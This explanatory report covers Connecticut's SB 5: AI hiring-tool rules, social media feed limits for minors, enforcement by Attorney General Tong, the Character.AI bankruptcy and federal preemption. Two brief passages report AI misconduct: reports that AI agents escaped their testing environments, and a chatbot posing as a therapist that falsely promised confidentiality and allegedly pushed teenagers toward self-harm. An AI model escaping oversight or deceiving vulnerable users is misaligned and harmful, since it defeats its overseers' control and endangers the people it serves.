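Most of these experiments tested general language models with prompts researchers wrote, not the commercial products employers buy, so they cannot show whether the hospital's tool is biased. They do show that results for one model or task are a poor guide to results for another. The hospital would need to test its own tool on the decision the hospital uses it for, and test it again whenever the vendor changes the model. A two-year-old test from the vendor's brochure would probably carry little weight under section 13, which expressly mentions recency and scope.

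### How Colorado and California compare

Colorado revised its 2024 AI law with SB 26-189. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the revised law, like Connecticut's, relies on disclosure and divides duties between developers and deployers. Law and the Workplace considers Colorado's law broader. Connecticut's rules cover only employment, while the broader state frameworks also cover areas such as housing and education.

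One of California's two sets of rules, the Civil Rights Council regulations in force since October 2025, applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools. These regulations make anti-bias testing relevant evidence, and Connecticut's list of factors for judging a test closely follows California's. California also treats a lack of testing as relevant, but Connecticut's text does not mention a lack of testing.

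California's privacy agency has separate regulations, whose rules on automated decisions are due to apply from January 1, 2027. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law will have to give notice before using a tool, explain its results on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. They must also assess the risks. These duties apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a score that only advises a recruiter could require a notice in Connecticut but not in California.

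### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

SB 5 does not settle whether an applicant can sue the company that made a biased tool. The leading case on that question is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in federal court in California in 2023. Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Lin found it plausible that Workday was an "agent" of its customers, because they may have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In the same order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin found that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

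In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed a collective action over age discrimination in the case, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On June 22, 2026, the judge also let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, those claims had a sufficient connection to the state because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools there. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that the class allegations are nationwide.

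Workday asked Lin on November 10 to break up the age collective and refuse to certify any class. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that the case involves three different features, which two companies built and each customer configures. This is a serious argument against one lawsuit for millions of applicants, but not evidence that any of the features is fair. The hearing on class certification is set for March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Lin has not ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

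Lin's rulings do not bind courts in Connecticut, but the federal laws at issue apply there too, so a rejected applicant could make the same argument against the hospital's vendor. The vendor's liability under state law is less certain. The provision that section 13 amends prohibits discrimination by an employer or through its agent, which does not clearly make the agent liable. Another provision bars "any person" from aiding discrimination, but Mobley's similar claim under California law failed in the early order because he had not alleged enough to support it. The hospital remains responsible for its own hiring decisions whatever the outcome of the case against Workday.

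## Personalised social media feeds for minors, from January 2028

Section 39 of SB 5 contains the last of the act's business duties to take effect. From January 1, 2028, a platform may not show a Connecticut user under 18 a feed ranked on that user's data unless a parent agrees. The platform must also try to find out which users are minors, show them a daily health warning and make restrictive settings the default on their accounts.

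Lamont and Tong modeled the proposal on measures in New York, California and Utah, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont and Attorney General Tong Announce Legislation* (2026). New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, also requires parental consent for personalized feeds, but it cannot take effect until the state attorney general issues final regulations.

### Which platforms and feeds the rule covers

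A covered platform is one that, as a significant part of its service, recommends or ranks text, images or videos that its users post or share. Online marketplaces and tools that schools use under contract are exempt. The section sets no minimum size, so even a hobby forum that puts its most popular posts first seems to be covered. LinkedIn asked for an exemption for career services, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee, but the enacted text has none.

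A platform may use information about a user or the user's device to rank posts only if at least one of these conditions is met:

- it has used reasonable methods to determine that the user is not a minor;
- a minor's parent or guardian has given verifiable consent;
- it does not persistently link the information to the user or device, and the information does not concern the user's past interactions with other people's posts;
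- the ranking relies on the user's privacy or accessibility settings, or on technical facts about the device;
- the user has expressly asked to see, block or prioritize a particular post, or posts from an account, page or group they subscribe to;
- the item is a private message;
- the item answers a specific search;
- the item comes next in an existing series from the same source;
- the ranking is necessary to comply with section 39 itself.

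A 14-year-old without a parent's consent could therefore still follow a favorite singer, search for guitar lessons, message friends and see the posts most popular with all users. But the platform could not use the guitar videos the teenager watched last week to choose what to show next.

A list of videos similar to the one on the screen is harder to classify. The platform might say it stores nothing about the user, but the teenager's choice of the current video is arguably a past interaction. Connecticut's exception for a series is looser than California's, which does not apply when the next video plays automatically.

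Platforms may not raise prices or offer minors a worse service because of the feed rule, except where compliance makes that necessary.

### The default settings for minors

A minor's account must start with four settings:

- at most one hour a day of personalized feed;
- no notifications about personalized recommendations between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time;
- no contact from users the minor is not connected to, who also cannot see or answer the minor's posts;
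- no content that the platform considers a violation of its own community standards.

The one-hour limit matters only after a parent has agreed to a personalized feed, because a minor can't get one without that consent. Other parts of the platform have no time limit, and a friend's message can still trigger a notification at midnight.

The contact setting depends on what "connected" means, which the act does not define. Blake Stacey, who runs a nonprofit platform, raised this problem at the committee stage. If anyone who follows a minor counts as connected, a stranger could get around the setting by following the minor. A careful platform would count only people the minor has approved.

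The content setting probably adds little. Platforms already remove much of what breaks their rules, and a platform with looser rules has less to block.

*Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), a press release from the Office of Governor Ned Lamont, says parents can change or remove every default. The law the Connecticut General Assembly enacted is narrower. Parents can choose different notification hours and a different daily limit, but the section gives them no way to unblock sensitive content. It lets them turn on the restricted contact mode, which is already on, but does not clearly let them turn it off. A platform that relied on the press release and removed the content filter at a parent's request could break the law.

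### Five hours on one app

The warning must state that the Surgeon General has linked social media to "significant mental health harms" and that it "has not been proven safe for young users". It must appear in black letters on a white background with a black border.

Suppose a 16-year-old uses one app from 7:00 to 7:30 a.m., from 3:00 to 6:00 p.m. and from 8:00 to 9:30 p.m., five hours in all. The app must show four warnings:

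- **7:00 a.m., first use:** at least 75% of the screen for at least 30 seconds, with no way to close it.
- **5:30 p.m., after three hours:** at least 25% of the screen for at least 10 seconds, unless the user closes it with a clearly visible "X".
- **8:30 p.m., after four hours:** the same smaller warning.
- **9:30 p.m., after five hours:** the same smaller warning again.

If the teenager closes none of them, the required minimum is one minute in five hours. The first 30 seconds come before the teenager has seen anything, and even a user who opens the app only to answer a message must wait through those 30 seconds.

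Each platform counts only the time spent on that platform. A teenager who spent one hour on each of five apps would see five 30-second warnings but no reminder later in the day.

### When a platform cannot tell a user's age

The act requires "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" methods of determining age but does not name any. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, told the committee that platforms can use face scans and digital IDs without collecting or storing sensitive data. Some platforms already estimate age from other clues. Meta, for example, uses AI to move suspected teenagers into restricted accounts, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors’ feeds are not protected* (2026).

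No estimate can reliably separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so some users' ages will remain unknown. Section 39 treats those users in different ways:

| What the platform finds | Personalized feed | Health warning | Default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is an adult | Allowed | Not required | Not required |
| The user is a minor | Needs a parent's consent | Required | Required |
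| The platform cannot tell | Allowed | Required | Required if the user is in fact a minor |

If reasonable checks fail to establish a user's age, the platform must presume for the feed rule that the user is an adult, unless it actually knows otherwise. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) described this presumption as optional in the original bill, but the act makes it mandatory. The warning rule, by contrast, exempts only users whom the platform has "reasonably determined" are not minors. A 34-year-old whose age the platform cannot determine would therefore get a personalized feed, but only after a 30-second warning meant for children.

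This combination is awkward, but it gives platforms a reason to identify adults, who might leave an app if a warning covered most of their screen every morning. The presumption alone would reward weak checks, since a platform could give a personalized feed to every user it failed to identify.

The default settings cause a more serious problem because they apply to anyone under 18, and the presumption of adulthood does not extend to these settings. If a 15-year-old whose age the platform did not know watched two hours of personalized videos, the platform would have followed the feed rule but arguably broken the one-hour limit. A court would probably avoid that result, because it would make the presumption almost useless, but the text does not rule it out.

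It is also unclear what happens when someone refuses an age check. If the platform could then treat the user's age as unknown, any teenager could refuse and receive the feed. Tong could argue that a check so easily avoided is not a reasonable method. The Family Institute of Connecticut Action, which supported the bill, asked legislators to reverse the presumption. That would have closed this gap but required every adult to prove their age to keep a personalized feed.

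### Deleting age data and publishing statistics

When a platform tries to check a user's age or obtain a parent's consent, it must delete the information it collected for that purpose immediately after the attempt, and it may not use the information for anything else. Both rules have an exception for information the platform needs to comply with federal law or another Connecticut law.

Trade groups had warned that age checks would expose users to identity theft and data breaches. Deleting the data promptly reduces that risk but does not prevent theft during the check. The platform can presumably keep the result, such as "adult", because otherwise it would have to recheck every user at each visit.

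The deletion rule fits poorly with the annual statistics, which are due from March 1, 2028. Each platform must publish:

- its total number of Connecticut users;
- the share of them for whom it obtained a parent's consent;
- the shares with the default settings on and off;
- the average time users spent on the platform each day, by age and hour of the day.

The last item requires users' ages, but the exception covers only *other* state laws, so a platform might not be able to keep age-check data for this purpose. It could use birth dates that people gave for another reason, but these are less reliable.

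The consent figure will also be hard to interpret, because it is a share of all users, not of minors. If a platform had one million Connecticut users, 100,000 of them minors, and obtained consent for 30,000, it would report 3%. Readers would need to know how many minors used the platform to work out that 30% of them had consent. Tong decides the form of the disclosure and could ask platforms to include the number of minors.

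### Whether a personalized feed is protected speech

At the committee stage, NetChoice and other trade groups argued that the bill violated the First Amendment by interfering with how platforms arrange posts, by burdening users with age checks, and by forcing platforms to display the state's message. The closest rulings concern California's SB 976, a 2024 law that also requires parental consent for personalized feeds and sets a one-hour default. (It is unrelated to California's AI laws with similar numbers.)

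On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block those rules for Meta, TikTok and Google. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains how the feeds work. A platform first removes posts that break its rules. Software then predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the predictions into one score that determines the ranking.

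Davila accepted that removing posts can be protected expression, because people write the rules and the rules reflect their values. But Davila considered the scores different because they convey no message from the company. On this view, the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", so showing someone cat videos does not express the company's approval of cats.

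The companies replied that their engineers decide what the software should aim for, and that removal and ranking are too closely connected to separate. They have a point, since a newspaper editor who prints whatever sells is still protected. But the law lets them promote any view to every teenager, as long as they do not use the teenager's data to do it. That seems a better reason to uphold the rule than the claim that ranking expresses nothing.

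In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behavior. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, also left the question open in September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Davila's order is preliminary, and the companies have appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that Davila refused to suspend the rules in the meantime. In September the companies asked the appeals court to suspend them, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026), and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

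Teenagers also have speech rights. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups argue that California's law keeps young people from using tools that spread their speech and help them find other people's. Davila answered a similar argument by saying that minors can still search for anything. That is true, but a lonely teenager may not know what to search for, and the Information Technology Industry Council told Connecticut legislators that algorithms help young people find a community.

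### Which parts of section 39 are most at risk

California's law has fared differently provision by provision, which gives some idea of how Connecticut's might:

| Connecticut rule | Closest rule elsewhere | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent and one-hour default | California | Judge refused to block it; appeal under way |
| Contact limited to connections | California's private mode | Appeals court refused to block it |
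| Age checks | California, from January 2027 | Appeals court found the challenge premature |
| Notification hours | California | Blocked |
| Annual statistics | California | Blocked |
| Health warning | Colorado | Blocked |

The private-mode rule passed intermediate scrutiny, a test for laws that affect speech without targeting its content, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025). The same court blocked a rule that let parents hide the number of "likes" on posts, because that rule targeted content, according to *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* by EPIC, a privacy group that supported California in the case. Connecticut has no rule about likes.

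Judge Davila blocked California's limits on notification hours and its disclosure duty in December 2024, according to EPIC's *Judge Allows California Regulation of Addictive Feeds to Go Into Effect*. Connecticut's notification rule may be easier to defend because it covers only personalized recommendations. There seems to be less reason to expect its annual statistics requirement to hold up better in court than California's disclosure duty.

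None of these rulings binds courts in Connecticut, which is in a different federal circuit. The Sixth Circuit has been more favourable to state limits. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the court revived an Ohio law that requires children under 16 to have a parent's consent to use social media at all. Ohio's law goes much further than Connecticut's feed rule, but the panel was split and decided that NetChoice was the wrong party to argue for children's rights.

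The health warning is the part most vulnerable to a legal challenge. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), a federal district judge in Colorado blocked a state law requiring platforms to tell minors about the health effects of social media. Under a lenient test, states can often make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell. Goldman (2025) reports in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* that the judge decided this test did not apply and that the law failed strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a speech law to pass.

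In May 2026 a bipartisan coalition of states supported Colorado's appeal, defending the notices as factual information about addictive products (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado*, 2026). The states also argued that protecting minors' mental health justified the law even under strict scrutiny (Curley, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, 2026). Colorado may since have withdrawn its appeal. *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a page from WLF, a legal group that opposed the law, dates the withdrawal to December 2, but there appears to be no other report of it.

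Connecticut has a somewhat better argument because its warning reports what the Surgeon General said and includes a statement that social media may have benefits. But a platform could fairly object that an association does not prove harm, and that covering three-quarters of a screen for 30 seconds is excessive for a one-sentence message. The warning is even harder to defend as a measure for children because it is also shown to adults whose age is unknown. Minnesota's 2025 warning law has a similar weakness, since it covers users of every age.

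If a court struck down the warning, the feed rule would probably survive, because Connecticut law generally treats the parts of an act as separable.

### What feed and time limits change

Supporters' best evidence at the committee stage came from Robert Keder, a pediatrician at the Connecticut Children's hospital system. He cited studies in which minors said that notifications, algorithmic feeds and endless scrolling kept them on platforms longer. The committee's report notes that another supporter's citations appeared to be AI-generated.

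A large experiment suggests that removing personalization reduces use. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of giving some adult Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the usual feed. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. The study found no significant effect on political polarization and did not study minors or their mental health.

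These results partly support opponents who told the committee that teenagers might see worse content without algorithms. Section 39 lets platforms keep removing harmful posts, but a feed ranked only by date or general popularity could still be worse in some ways than one that takes a teenager's interests into account.

Time limits can help people who keep to them. In *No More FOMO*, Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018) studied 143 university students and asked some of them to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to 10 minutes per app per day for three weeks. Loneliness and depression fell in this group compared with the students who used the apps as usual. The study was small, its participants were mostly adults, and they knew they were cutting back, which may have affected how they said they felt.

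A time limit does much less if teenagers can dismiss it. TikTok found that its 60-minute prompt, which teenagers could get past by entering a passcode, cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. Connecticut's limit should be more effective because section 39 provides only for a verified parent to change it, although many parents may raise it when their child complains.

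The limit also applies to each platform separately. A teenager whose parents consented on five apps could watch five hours of personalized feed a day without any of the apps breaking the rule.

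## How Attorney General William Tong enforces the act

No enforcement action under SB 5 appears to be public as of early December 2026. The first duties took effect only two months ago, and the rules on AI companions have not yet taken effect. Tong has so far based his AI cases on older consumer protection and privacy laws.

The state could also be investigating a company without the public knowing. Records of CUTPA investigations are generally public, but the state can withhold them for up to 18 months while the investigation is open, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices* (2026). A company's answers to a formal demand for information can stay secret until the investigation ends. If the state opened an inquiry into an image generator on October 1, 2026, the file might not become public until April 2028.

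### From a complaint to a court order

CUTPA divides enforcement between the Commissioner of Consumer Protection and the Attorney General. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, inspect business premises and demand a written report with supporting documents. After a hearing, the commissioner can order a company to stop the practice, fine it, or make it repay customers if the amount is under $10,000. The Attorney General brings the court cases.

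SB 5 makes the Attorney General the sole enforcer of most of its business duties and does not mention the commissioner's role. A company that received a subpoena from the commissioner would have a weak argument that only Tong can act against it, because collecting evidence for the Attorney General is not the same as enforcing the law. The commissioner's own hearings and fines are harder to reconcile with the act's use of "solely", so most disputes will probably end in court or in a settlement.

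In court, the state can ask for three main remedies:

- **An injunction**, which orders the company to stop the violation. Each breach of the order can cost up to $25,000.
- **Restitution**, which returns money or property that the company obtained through the violation.
- **A civil penalty** of up to $5,000 for each willful violation.

Connecticut's courts can find a violation "willful" without proof that the company actually knew its practice was unfair or deceptive, according to a case note in Counsel Stack's *Civil penalties* (2026). Judges also do not have to consider whether anyone was harmed when deciding whether to impose a penalty. This helps the state enforce the act's notice rules, since it can be hard to show what harm a missing notice caused.

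Suppose a company runs an AI companion with 20,000 users in Connecticut and in February 2027 still has no protocol for detecting suicidal messages. The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A court could treat the missing protocol as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $5,000. But section 5 forbids an operator from providing a companion "to a user" without a protocol, which supports counting each user as a separate violation, for a maximum of $100 million.

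A court can set any penalty up to the maximum, and would be unlikely to approach $100 million for a small company that fixed the problem quickly. An injunction might worry the company more, because if the company ignored an order to install a protocol, the state could seek up to $25,000 for each breach without having to prove it was willful.

Many cases never reach that stage. CUTPA lets the commissioner accept an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company promises to change its conduct and may pay a settlement, restitution and the cost of the investigation. The company does not admit breaking the law, and the state can reopen the case later. The Attorney General can presumably settle SB 5 cases on similar terms.

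### Who can sue under each section

CUTPA normally gives individuals their own right to sue, in section 42-110g of the state's general statutes. That section also provides for class actions, legal costs and court orders, according to the outline in Justia's *Unfair Trade Practices* (2014). Most of SB 5's enforcement clauses switch it off, but the text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted is not uniform:

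| Duty | Enforcer | Lawsuits by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions (section 1, now in Public Act 26-100) | Attorney General only | Ruled out |
| Frontier developers' employees (section 2) | Attorney General | No express right, though an older whistleblower law allows some suits |
| Companions: crisis protocols and AI notices (section 5) | Attorney General only | Ruled out |
| Companions: minors (section 6) | Attorney General only | Not expressly ruled out |
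| Employment-tool notices (sections 8–11) | Attorney General only | Ruled out |
| Employment discrimination (sections 13 and 14) | Human rights commission and courts | Individuals can bring complaints |
| Provenance data (section 15) | Attorney General only | Ruled out |
| Mass-layoff disclosure (section 26) | None named | No express right |
| State agencies' use of AI (section 38) | None named | No express right |
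| Social media (section 39) | No exclusive enforcer | Not ruled out |

The penalties are uneven too. A frontier developer faces a maximum of $1,000, while an AI company could owe up to $5,000 for willfully omitting a subscription notice. The state does not have to prove willfulness against a frontier developer, but the lower maximum is still hard to justify for rules about catastrophic risk. Only the employment-tool notices have a cure period.

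The act's bans on private lawsuits cover only violations of the act itself. *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)*, from the Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection, explains that a person can sue under CUTPA over an unfair or deceptive practice even if no statute specifically bans it. If a chatbot company advertised unlimited messages but secretly capped them, a subscriber who lost money could therefore sue for deception without relying on the act's subscription rule.

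Section 6 is less clear because it lacks section 5's express ban on private suits. A parent's lawyer could argue that section 5 wouldn't need that ban if the word "solely" were enough to rule out private suits. But the ordinary meaning of "solely" supports ruling them out, as does the legislators' decision in April to remove families' right to sue.

### Whether parents could sue over a personalized feed

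The argument for private suits is much stronger under section 39, which covers social media. Its enforcement clause provides only that a violation "shall be deemed an unfair or deceptive trade practice". The act's five other clauses that rely on CUTPA name the Attorney General as the sole enforcer. Courts often assume that such a difference within one law is intentional, so a parent could plausibly sue a platform under section 42-110g. On the same reading, the Commissioner of Consumer Protection could hold hearings and fine platforms.

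The omission may have been an accident. Section 39 came from Lamont's separate social media proposal, and whoever merged it into SB 5 may not have matched its enforcement clause to the others. But a court would have to add words to the section to correct that mistake.

Even if private suits are possible, most parents would have trouble winning one. CUTPA requires a private plaintiff to show an ascertainable loss of money or property. A 14-year-old who watched a personalized feed on a free app without a parent's consent has not clearly lost either. A parent who paid for counseling might claim that expense as a loss, but would have to prove that the feed caused the problem.

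Families would have a stronger case if a platform charged them more because of the feed rule, which Section 39 generally forbids. If a platform charged $3 a month for a version without personalized ranking, the $3 would be the loss, and a class action could combine thousands of such claims.

The rules do not begin until January 2028, so legislators could still clarify in 2027 whether private suits are allowed. Platforms have reason to ask for a sentence that excludes them, while parents' groups could ask for one that expressly allows them.

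### One enforcer or many

Businesses have good reasons to prefer a single enforcer. Several duties depend on vague terms, such as "evidence-based methods" and "excessively praising" a minor, and one office can apply them more consistently than many private lawyers can. A company can also explain itself to the Attorney General's staff and correct a mistake before anyone sues. If individuals could sue, a technical error in a notice sent to 100,000 people could lead to an expensive class action even if nobody relied on the notice.

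The Connecticut AFL-CIO wanted a private right to sue under the employment rules. The main argument for such a right is that a single office cannot pursue every violation and may have other priorities. New York City's hiring law shows that a duty can achieve little when its only enforcer is ineffective. Tong's successor may also care less about AI.

State enforcement may also do little for the people a violation hurts. Restitution returns what a company took from its customers. If an AI companion encouraged a teenager to self-harm, the family might get back a few months of subscription fees, while any civil penalty would go to the state.

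Families can still bring claims outside SB 5, such as negligence or product liability. Earlier in 2026, Character.AI, a chatbot company whose users talk to invented characters, settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). But a family that relies on general law may have to persuade a court that the company owed their child a particular protection. A right for families to sue under section 6 would have settled much of that argument.

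The case for allowing private suits is strongest for the rules on AI companions, because violations can cause severe harm that restitution does little to repair. Missing provenance data in an image file rarely harms any particular person, so private suits are hardest to justify there.

### What Tong has said about AI

In the September 16 release, Tong said that AI companies know "what they are doing is reckless and potentially catastrophic" and are continuing anyway. He called the competition between them an arms race and promised to respond with legislation and litigation. He added that "Trump's Washington is unable and unwilling to do this work", leaving it to the states. The release also misdated several of the act's duties.

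A week later, Connecticut joined a coalition of 26 state and territorial attorneys general that asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. In their letter, they called for safety protocols for the most advanced systems and cited reports that AI agents had escaped their testing environments, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). The letter is consistent with Tong's remarks about Washington, since he can want federal rules without expecting Congress to pass them.

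Tong has also used powers outside the act. In an earlier memo on discrimination, he took the position that existing law covers AI. In October his office asked the state's utility regulator to review how utility companies use AI (Roman, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). He will also enforce the social media rules, which he helped Lamont propose.

To enforce the technical duties, Tong's office will need people who can test a crisis detector or check whether a watermark survives an upload. Section 35 gives the office some help by requiring Tong to work with a nonprofit to appoint a technology fellow. The fellow will help the office learn about AI, cybersecurity and data privacy, and will advise on proposed legislation and on materials for the office's education and enforcement work.

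The section provides no new money for the fellowship, which must be funded "within available appropriations". One fellow could help substantially with a single case, for example by working out which internal test results to demand from a chatbot company, but could not regularly test every large AI companion, image generator and hiring tool in use in the state.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Tong's most prominent AI case concerns what happens to users' private chats when a chatbot company fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, Connecticut and 39 other members of a bipartisan coalition filed a notice asking that any sale protect children and other users.

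The notice followed a multistate investigation that had found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI had already restricted minors' access to some features, but the states worried that these restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them.

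Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the notice also described a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because they may depend on data the company had no right to collect.

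The states' first filing set nine conditions for handling user data, but the draft sale contract left out all of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

On November 24, Tong, joined by the attorneys general of 40 other states and the District of Columbia, announced a challenge to Character.AI's auction of its app and user data. Ten days earlier, the company had chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old company that did not disclose its owners. The sale would cover the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private*.

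The states objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and could sell the data again. Some of the chats concern suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and the company links each one to the user's profile and location data. The states asked the court to reject the bidder and the sale terms, and to deny it a $350,000 fee if someone else won. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions that protect users. The coalition had separately objected to a plan to license some of the company's assets to Disney.

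Judge Brendan Shannon gave them part of what they wanted. He let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding, but only if Character.AI named its backer. Harrison Dupré reports that the company then identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license and some of the company's legal claims for $20 million. The court must still approve both sales, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

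Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to Smirks and Pangs. The states had asked for children's chats to be left out of the sale, so their pressure probably helped. But the promise can protect only users the company has identified as minors. If a 15-year-old signed up as a 19-year-old, their chats would presumably go to the buyer with the adults' accounts.

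Adults have gained less. The company says the buyer will receive their information so that they can keep using their accounts and chat histories, and that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. That public commitment is weaker than the binding conditions the states requested, and the states still opposed the sale after the auction.

These objections all rely on older laws, but the act may soon matter to the new owner. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around December 31, the day before Connecticut's companion rules begin. In their November filing, the states warned that new chatbot laws in Connecticut and elsewhere could lead to further violations. If Smirks and Pangs let minors back into open-ended chats, section 6 would require protections against sexual conversations and manipulation, whatever the sale contract said. The section would not restrict what the company did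 with old chats, which privacy law and the bankruptcy court still govern.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Connecticut does not appear to be among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (Associated Press, via CP24, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents in June, but it is unclear whether Connecticut was part of that group.

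The eight states are suing under their general consumer protection laws. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry instead of one company.

States can win large settlements under general consumer laws, without an AI statute. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Tong could bring a similar case against a chatbot company under CUTPA without waiting for January.

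For conduct after January 1, Tong would have a simpler case to prove. Instead of persuading a court that a chatbot's design was unfair, he could show that the company lacked a crisis protocol or had failed to take adequate measures against romantic conversations with minors. He would need evidence about the current product, and the October lawsuits may rely on incidents from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, has since reported that some of those protections do not work as intended, so Tong's office could start by testing them.

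## Whether federal action could block or override the act

Tong can enforce the act only as long as federal law allows it. Congress could preempt the act by passing a law that displaces it. A court could rule that some of its duties violate the US Constitution. Federal agencies could withhold money from the state unless it agrees not to enforce the act. None of these appears to have happened by early December 2026, although President Donald Trump has called for using all three against state AI laws.

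Trump cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress has to make that law, and a federal agency can override a state only with powers Congress has given it. An executive order tells federal officials how to use the powers they already have. An operator whose AI companion has no crisis protocol in January 2027 can't use Trump's order as a defense.

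### Trump's December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In the text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gave federal officials several tasks:

- The US Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
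- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any that make AI models alter truthful outputs or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- Commerce also had to bar the listed states from part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them during the grant.
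- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- After Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The advisers' bill must not override lawful state rules on child safety, on AI data centers (with some exceptions), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These limits apply only to the bill, so the task force can still challenge a child safety law in court, and an agency can still attach a condition to a grant because of one. The child safety exception therefore does not fully protect Connecticut's rules on AI companions for minors.

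The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, but Commerce had not released it by April 29, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). A list published on time could not have included SB 5, which the legislature passed in May.

The administration also issued a legislative framework in March, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. In July it proposed action against state AI laws it considers ideological. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the proposal mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

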